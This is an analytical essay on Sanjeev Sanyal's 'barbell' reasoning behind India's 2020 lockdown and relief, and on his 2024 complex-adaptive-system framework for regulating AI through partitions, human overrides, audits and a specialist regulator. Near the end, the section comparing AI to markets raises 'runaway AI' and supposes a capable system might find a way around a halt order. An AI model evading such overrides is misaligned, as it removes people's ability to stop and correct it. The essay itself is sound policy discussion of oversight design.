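Sanyal described both parts of the barbell strategy for economic policy within a month of the lockdown's start, before anyone could know the results, though the name seems to have come later. Swarajya's *Principal Economic Adviser Sanjeev Sanyal Explains the Thought Process* reports tweets from 27 March 2020, two days into the lockdown, in which he said India preferred a step-by-step response to a "big bang". Jha's *Financial System Must Be a Special Focus*, an interview apparently from the first weeks of the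 lockdown, quotes him on a "feedback based approach" and the danger of cascading defaults. On 22 April he told investors that the government had to "hedge for the worst" and would probably announce several medium-sized packages, according to Lokmat Times' *Govt did not want to give one big package* (2020).

The evidence is weaker for the lockdown, which was not an economic adviser's decision. Sanyal said at the time that nothing else would matter if India lost control of the epidemic. His statement shows the government's priority, but an official who simply believed the worst forecast would have said the same.

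The 2020-21 Survey mentions the barbell only briefly and gives several other reasons for the lockdown. One is work by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent on choosing the policy that does best in the worst case, which is at least close to Sanyal's reasoning. Another is research on the 1918 influenza pandemic, which India's Ministry of Finance says guided the country's response. Some of that research was from 2007, so officials could have used it. But the main study behind the claim that early lockdowns help an economy recover is dated 10 April 2020 in the ministry's reference list, more than two weeks after the lockdown began.

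Not all economists close to the government shared the reasoning either. Thapar reports in *'Too Soon to Say Lockdown Was Needed,' Says Modi Economic Adviser* that V. Anantha Nageswaran, then a member of the prime minister's economic council and later chief economic adviser, thought it was too early to judge whether India had needed the lockdown.

The protective leg of the barbell also changed, from mainly the lockdown in the Yojana article to mainly food, cash and credit in the 2021-22 Survey. So the barbell was probably a fair description of the finance ministry's thinking in the spring of 2020, but little evidence shows that it led to the lockdown.

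### Was a national lockdown a good hedge?

The best argument for the lockdown is that waiting was dangerous. In *COVID-19 and India*, written the day before the lockdown began, Bery (2020) described massive uncertainty about the disease and the economy but warned that delay could be harmful. Infections were growing exponentially and could not be undone, whereas the government could lift a lockdown after a week. A year later, a Business Standard columnist argued that most people would agree no government could have risked going without one.

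However, this hedge was extremely expensive, unlike an investor's safe assets. In a paper that Janata Weekly reprinted as *A Critique of the Indian Government's Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the economist Jayati Ghosh cites an estimate that about 120 million people lost their jobs in April 2020 alone. For someone who lives on each day's earnings, two months without work may itself be the worst case. A former chief economic adviser made this point in Business Standard in May 2020, writing of deaths "on both sides of the ledger" and calling for a quick reopening.

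Ray and Subramanian (2020), in *An Interim Report on India's Lockdown*, explain why a government might overlook deaths from hunger, debt, violence and stress. These deaths are much less visible than deaths from COVID-19, so a government that fears blame will do more to prevent deaths from the virus. On this view, India hedged against the worst outcome that people would notice, though a less visible outcome might have been worse.

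Thakur and Nayyar, in *The Coronavirus Pandemic*, go further and argue that the lockdown hurt the poor without flattening the curve. The ministry replies that the lockdown pushed the peak back to September and that India used the delay to expand testing. In January 2020, a single laboratory was doing fewer than 100 tests a day. A year later, more than 2,300 laboratories were doing a million a day. This growth is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the delay was due to the lockdown.

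Critics can also use Sanyal's general theory against him. The prime minister closed a country of 1.35 billion people with about four hours' notice, in one central decision, without a trial or local variation. In April Sanyal told investors that there was "no logic in keeping Sikkim shut", since the state had no cases, and that India would eventually need to reopen area by area. Defenders can reply that officials had too few tests in March to know which areas were safe. But officials could still have given people a few days to get home. Giving notice might have caused a rush that spread the virus, but people rushed home anyway when the lockdown was imposed.

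In the Yojana article, Sanyal writes that policymakers knew they could not correct course later with so large a population, so any strategy was "a one-way street" which they would have to follow to the end. Almost immediately afterwards, he describes a policy of step-by-step updating. The two claims cannot both be true, because a government that cannot change course cannot act on new information.

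Sanyal may have meant only that a government can relax a lockdown at any time but cannot go back to containing a virus once it has spread everywhere. This is a good reason to start strict, and most of his argument would then hold. But lockdowns also do permanent harm, since a bankrupt workshop does not reopen when the lockdown ends. Sanyal should have expected this, because he counts irreversibility among the basic features of a complex system.

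### How well did the government protect people?

Ghosh puts the number of migrant workers at 100 to 150 million and considers them the worst affected. Many lost their wages and lodging at once and, with trains and buses stopped, set out for their villages on foot. The relief was poorly designed for them. The free grain went to people on the ration rolls, and most ration cards worked only near home. A scheme to make the cards valid across the country did not reach 34 of the 36 states and territories until August 2021. The cash went to women with a particular kind of account, and 500 rupees was about two and a half days' pay on the rural jobs scheme.

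Ray and Subramanian concluded in May 2020 that India's lockdown met every international standard but its relief package met none. *Save India's Economy*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, describes the first package, about 1% of GDP, as small even compared with those of other emerging markets in Asia. In May the government announced another package, which it valued at 20 trillion rupees, or about 10% of GDP. But that total included central bank measures, and Carnegie Endowment (2020) reports that most Indian economists put the true fiscal cost at around 1% of GDP.

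Several prominent economists wanted the government to spend an extra 5% of GDP. Sanyal argued that a large stimulus would be wasted while supply was impaired, and some evidence supports him. In simulations by the economist Sudipto Mundle, spending on that scale turned the recession into growth of 3.6%, but with double-digit inflation and an unsustainable current account deficit. Mundle preferred 3% of GDP. Even without a large stimulus, inflation had been above the central bank's upper limit of 6% since June.

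But this is an argument against stimulus, and the migrants needed relief. Stranded families had to eat whether or not the factories were open, and there was food to buy, since farm output grew by 3.6% that year. The ministry observed that balances in the basic bank accounts rose between April and June, and took this as a sign that people were saving out of caution. This suggests that more cash would have done little for demand at the time, though the extra savings would still have better protected families against the next shock.

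In April, Sanyal said the government was holding back resources for a long crisis. That makes sense for stimulus, which can wait until it will do more good, but much less sense for the protective leg of a barbell, which has to be large enough to cover the worst case from the start. If the government was going to impose one of the world's strictest lockdowns as a hedge, it needed to spend much more on the people the lockdown would hurt.

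It also needed to maintain its protection against the disease while cases were low. A government that distrusts forecasts should keep paying for spare oxygen and hospital beds after the danger seems to have passed. In early 2021, however, the ministry was congratulating the country on avoiding a second wave, and Sanyal told Invest India that a forecast of 11% growth for the coming year was very conservative.

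## How the 2024 AI paper applies the same ideas

By November 2023 Sanyal was applying his framework to artificial intelligence. In a Hindustan Times article, *How Best To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sanyal and Dudani 2023), he and Chirag Dudani, then an assistant consultant at the EAC-PM, suggested that governments regulate AI much as they regulate markets, with partitions, transparency, control points and accountability. In January 2024 they and Pranav Sharma, a science diplomacy consultant at the Indian National Science Academy, followed it with a working paper. The EAC-PM published the paper but disclaimed any endorsement by the council or the government. Sanyal has since repeated most of its argument in his own talks, so it is fair to treat it as his view, though not only his.

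### The case against sorting AI by risk

In *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024) mainly criticise ex-ante regulation, meaning rules based on a risk assessment made before the regulated technology is in use. They argue that nobody can make such an assessment for AI, because AI behaves like a complex adaptive system and small changes can cascade into large effects. Their example is a face recognition program whose settings are chosen by another program. If that other program changes unexpectedly, so does the face recognition program.

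Sanyal and colleagues reject four existing approaches on these grounds. The EU's AI Act, on which negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, sorts systems into four levels of risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk uses in areas such as health care and policing, and few on the rest. They object that a system can move from low risk to high risk as its uses, context or abilities change. They think the American and British approaches are too weak. In 2023 the United States relied mainly on voluntary promises from AI companies, while Britain gave its existing regulators principles without legal force.

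China does compel developers to register their algorithms with the state and submit a security self-assessment. The authors complain that officials do this in secret, and they cite the "likely lab-leak origin of Covid-19" as evidence that secrecy ends badly. This is poor evidence, because scientists still dispute where the virus came from, and one of the three articles the authors cite for the lab leak is a Science report about studies pointing to an animal market. Even a confirmed lab leak would reveal little about algorithm registers, and the authors themselves want a national one.

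Their objection to the EU Act is stronger, though it is more convincing for some risks than others. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice because a government computer system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. Officials trusted the system, which also dropped thousands of other families. A program that decides who gets food should have a human check and a right of appeal, and seeing this did not require forecasting how AI would evolve. The EU Act's high-risk list includes essential services.

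A list helps much less when a system looks harmless but causes trouble through its connections to other systems, the case that most interests Sanyal. But a regulator could keep a list for the harms it can foresee and add other safeguards for the rest. Pattanaik wants India to borrow the EU's risk-based design.

### Five principles and their models in finance

Sanyal and colleagues propose five principles, each with a rough counterpart in financial regulation. They regard finance as proof that governments can manage a system they cannot predict.

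| Principle | One measure the authors propose | Counterpart in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and partitions | Run each AI system in an isolated software environment | Margin requirements and exposure limits |
| Human overrides and authorization chokepoints | Require several qualified people to approve a high-risk action | Circuit breakers that halt trading |
| Transparency and explainability | Write a standard factsheet on each system's data, training, performance and known limits | Audited accounts |
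| Distinct accountability | Decide in advance who is liable when a system fails | Personal liability of directors |
| A specialist regulator | Keep national registers of algorithms and of unexpected events | The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) |

A guardrail limits what one system may do, for example by keeping AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons. A partition separates systems so a failure in one does not spread to the others.

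The circuit breaker is the clearest example of regulation without prediction. Suppose an exchange suspends trading whenever its main index has fallen 10% in a day. It can do this by watching the index, without knowing whether a war, a rumour or a faulty trading program caused the fall. In a podcast reported in Business Today's *‘SEBI for AI’* (2025), Sanyal said that regulating the stock market doesn't require knowing where a share price is going.

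AI has no number like a market price, which publicly reflects everyone's behaviour every second. The 2024 paper calls for "clear, technically defined thresholds" but doesn't say what a regulator should measure. A regulator could count how often a system tries to reach data outside its permissions, or how often staff reverse its decisions, but each of these measures suits only some systems.

Stopping is also less disruptive in a market. Most shareholders can wait an hour to sell, but a hospital or power grid that depends on AI needs something else to take over at once. Anil Kumar Lahoti, who chairs India's telecom regulator, made a similar point in September 2026 when he called for services to continue if an AI function becomes unavailable, according to The Pioneer's *AI offers huge opportunity, but safeguards, human oversight essential* (2026). There is no evidence that he got the idea from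 the working paper.

SEBI's experience with automated trading is a useful test of the comparison. Praveen Kamat, who joined SEBI in 2008, described it on a February 2026 panel with Sanyal, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Secure Finance Risk-Based AI Policy for the Banking Sector* (2026). One firm began algorithmic trading in India in 2004. Four years later, SEBI's surveillance staff were puzzled to see a thousand orders arrive within a couple of microseconds. SEBI issued rules in 2010, once the practice had reached critical mass, and algorithmic trading kept growing. Kamat presented this as a success, and it closely resembles Sanyal's approach to GST, which was to let the system run, watch it and correct it. But the rules came six years after the trading began, and SEBI set no special limits on it in the meantime.

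### What carries over from the economic work

The working paper does not refer to Sanyal's earlier writing or mention the barbell, so any link to them is an interpretation, though an easy one to make. Like the barbell's safe end, guardrails, partitions and overrides limit the worst outcome without anyone estimating its probability. Continuous monitoring, the register of unexpected events and a regulator that keeps revising its rules serve the same purpose as the dog's repeated looks at the Frisbee. The paper's stated aim is to set limits now and adapt them as needed, not to forecast AI's course over decades, which is close to the Agile approach in the Economic Survey.

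However, protection in the 2021-22 Survey was mainly food, cash and credit, while in the AI paper it is almost entirely preventing failures and stopping them from spreading. Someone wrongly ruined by an AI system could pursue the liable company, but would get no relief in the meantime.

The 2024 paper, however, recommends a more careful approach to trials than the government took with GST. It proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products under supervision before releasing them more widely.

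### Partitions for every system

The proposal for partitions fits worst with Sanyal's other work. The authors want partitions between all AI systems, whatever the apparent risk, and want the state to discourage an "Internet of Everything". This rule is fixed in advance for systems that nobody has built yet. Sanyal could defend it as one of the few simple rules his framework allows, and a firebreak works without anyone predicting where a fire will start. But foresters can't clear a strip around every tree, so they have to assess the risk and decide where a fire would do the most damage or spread the fastest.

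Partitions also look much like the zoning in Chandigarh, a city Sanyal considers a failure. He now wants to keep financial AI separate from the AI that runs infrastructure. If mixing activities makes cities more inventive, connecting programs may do the same for software. A general rule against such connections would give up any benefits before anyone knew what they were.

Sanyal and his co-authors call themselves "agnostic to risk assessment" in their conclusion, but in the section on accountability they recommend "categorizing sectors and apps by risk level". They also want human approval for high-risk actions, which means someone has to decide which actions are high-risk. The best way to make the argument consistent is to separate how much damage a system could do from how likely it is to do it. A regulator doesn't need to predict a program's behaviour to see that it could flood a valley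 if it can open the gates of a dam. Sorting systems by what they control today would fit the rest of the framework well, and is much of what the EU Act does.

Sanyal's favourite illustration of the need for partitions is the outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update disrupted airports and cash machines around the world. He points out that the software was static, and that a fault in an AI system that keeps changing would be harder to track down. But the security company CrowdStrike sent the same update to millions of Windows computers, which then failed separately. A partition between airports and banks would have made no difference, because the fault did not spread from one to the other.

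The same would be true of partitioned AI systems that all rely on one underlying model. Ajay Kumar Chaudhary, who gave the keynote before Sanyal's 2026 panel, warned that a few firms control such models. It is odd that Sanyal and his co-authors don't ask for variety here, since it is the obvious protection and was his main buffer against disaster in the Hinduism essay.

### Matthan's criticism

Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal whom the authors thank, later criticised the paper in *CAS Regulations for AI*, a piece for his Mint column, Ex Machina. He calls the CAS approach "refreshingly novel" and supports the specialist regulator, but thinks the authors overlooked how companies build AI. In another Ex Machina piece, *Assembly Theory*, he also argues for principle-based regulation of complex technology.

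Matthan thinks it is probably too late for partitions. Developers build on shared components, so isolating the AI in a power grid would mean building it from scratch. A partial answer is to put the partition around the model, so that a bank, for example, can use the same model as everyone else but deny it the authority to move money. Users of the same model would still share its faults. This approach also wouldn't create the "partition walls" inside deep-learning models that the paper suggests without giving a method.

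He also doubts that anyone can trace a failure to one party when software from several companies is so closely linked. Sanyal has since offered a good reply. On the 2026 panel he argued that the law should name the responsible party beforehand, and he chose whoever releases the algorithm for public use, even if the fault lies in the data. Nobody would then need to work out who caused the failure. The rule is clear, but it is harsh on a developer whose program somebody else misuses, and it gives the user little reason to take care. In 2024 he and his co-authors wanted to divide responsibility among developers, operators and users.

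Matthan objects that human overseers are slower than machines and often biased. The comparison with finance supports his view more than the authors' view, because a stock market's circuit breaker trips automatically rather than by manual override, and people decide what to do afterwards. Automatic stops with human restarts would probably suit fast AI systems better than asking a person to approve each step.

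Matthan would also rather have an accurate reading of a medical scan than an explainable one. But Sanyal told the panel that regulators should shut down an AI system if its makers cannot explain its results. He compared this to company audits, but an auditor checks a company's accounts and doesn't have to explain its share price. A comparable AI audit would check records, test results and controls. The Leap Blog (2026) warns that if regulators demand more explanation and documentation, banks will choose the models that are easiest to document over the ones that suit them best, or put off using AI.

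### How far is AI like a market?

A market adapts because traders keep changing their behaviour in response to one another. A typical AI model doesn't, because the internal numbers set during training stay the same until the developer changes them. Its answers can vary because the software chooses words partly at random, but this is random variation, like rolling dice, rather than adaptation. In June 2026 Sanyal called AI a "non-deterministic complex system", according to *India’s AI Strategy* (2026). Being non-deterministic is neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour that worries him. The butterfly effect, which the 2024 paper cites repeatedly, occurs in fully deterministic systems.

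The best reply is that the adaptive system is larger than the model and includes the companies that update it, the people who find new uses for it and the other programs it interacts with. The Leap Blog points out that a bank rents its models, and that they change continuously. This reply seems right, but it weakens the case against assessing risks in advance. If a version of a model stays fixed, it is worth testing before release, even though the tests will miss much of what happens when it interacts with other systems.

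The authors also claim that financial regulation "has proven effective for market oversight across decades of turmoil". Yet the 2008 crisis happened in countries that had specialist regulators, mandatory audits and personal liability for directors. Sanyal could answer that unregulated markets would have done worse and that the financial system survived. It survived partly because central banks and treasuries rescued it, and no institution could do the same after an AI disaster.

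The comparison is weakest for "runaway AI", the danger the authors put first, in which systems improve themselves until people lose control of them. The authors concede near the end that self-improvement has "no parallel in capital markets". An exchange can stop trading by ordering a halt, but a sufficiently capable AI system might find a way around one, so engineers would need to test the override on that system before relying on it. Those tests would be the kind of ex-ante assessment that the authors distrust.

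### Sanyal and India since 2024

Sanyal has kept his main argument but changed some details. In the 2025 podcast he wanted foreign companies operating in India to explain how their systems work. By February 2026 he was slightly more favourable to the American approach, which he now described as control through lawsuits. He said it works better "in some ways", because companies know that a serious failure could ruin them, though the punishment comes too late to prevent the harm. He suggested audits only for AI above some threshold, which is another category set in advance. In June he added that AI will eventually need a global body comparable to SWIFT, the bank messaging network, or the International Monetary Fund. Neither is mainly a regulator, so it is unclear what powers he has in mind.

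The Indian government has gone back and forth on regulating AI. In March 2024, two months after the working paper, the IT ministry told companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later after the industry objected. According to Pattanaik, the ministry saw no need for a separate AI law in November 2025, the month it published its AI governance guidelines. Those guidelines suggest that India may need to amend copyright law to allow large-scale training, according to EY's *AI governance guidelines*. Sanyal also named copyright as his priority for reform, but he was asking who owns what an AI system produces.

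Nadkarni (2026) reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw signalled a change of approach on 11 June 2026. In July the ministry's top civil servant said it was probably time to look at separate legislation.

Existing regulators have been doing much of the work of regulating AI. In August 2025 the Reserve Bank of India published a report suggesting that banks adopt board-approved policies covering an AI system's whole life cycle, and in June 2026 the insurance regulator set up a group on AI, according to Business Standard (2026). This is closer to the British approach than to the single regulator proposed in the 2024 paper, which contrasted the two.

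The Reserve Bank also takes a different view of punishment. Murlidhar Manchala, one of its officials, told the 2026 panel that supervisors should be lenient about a firm's first lapse if it had safeguards in place and looked for the root cause. Sanyal wants people to have "skin in the game", and fear of personal ruin would make developers more careful. But he also wants a regulator that learns from incident reports, and the people who know most about a failure are less likely to report it if they expect to go to jail.
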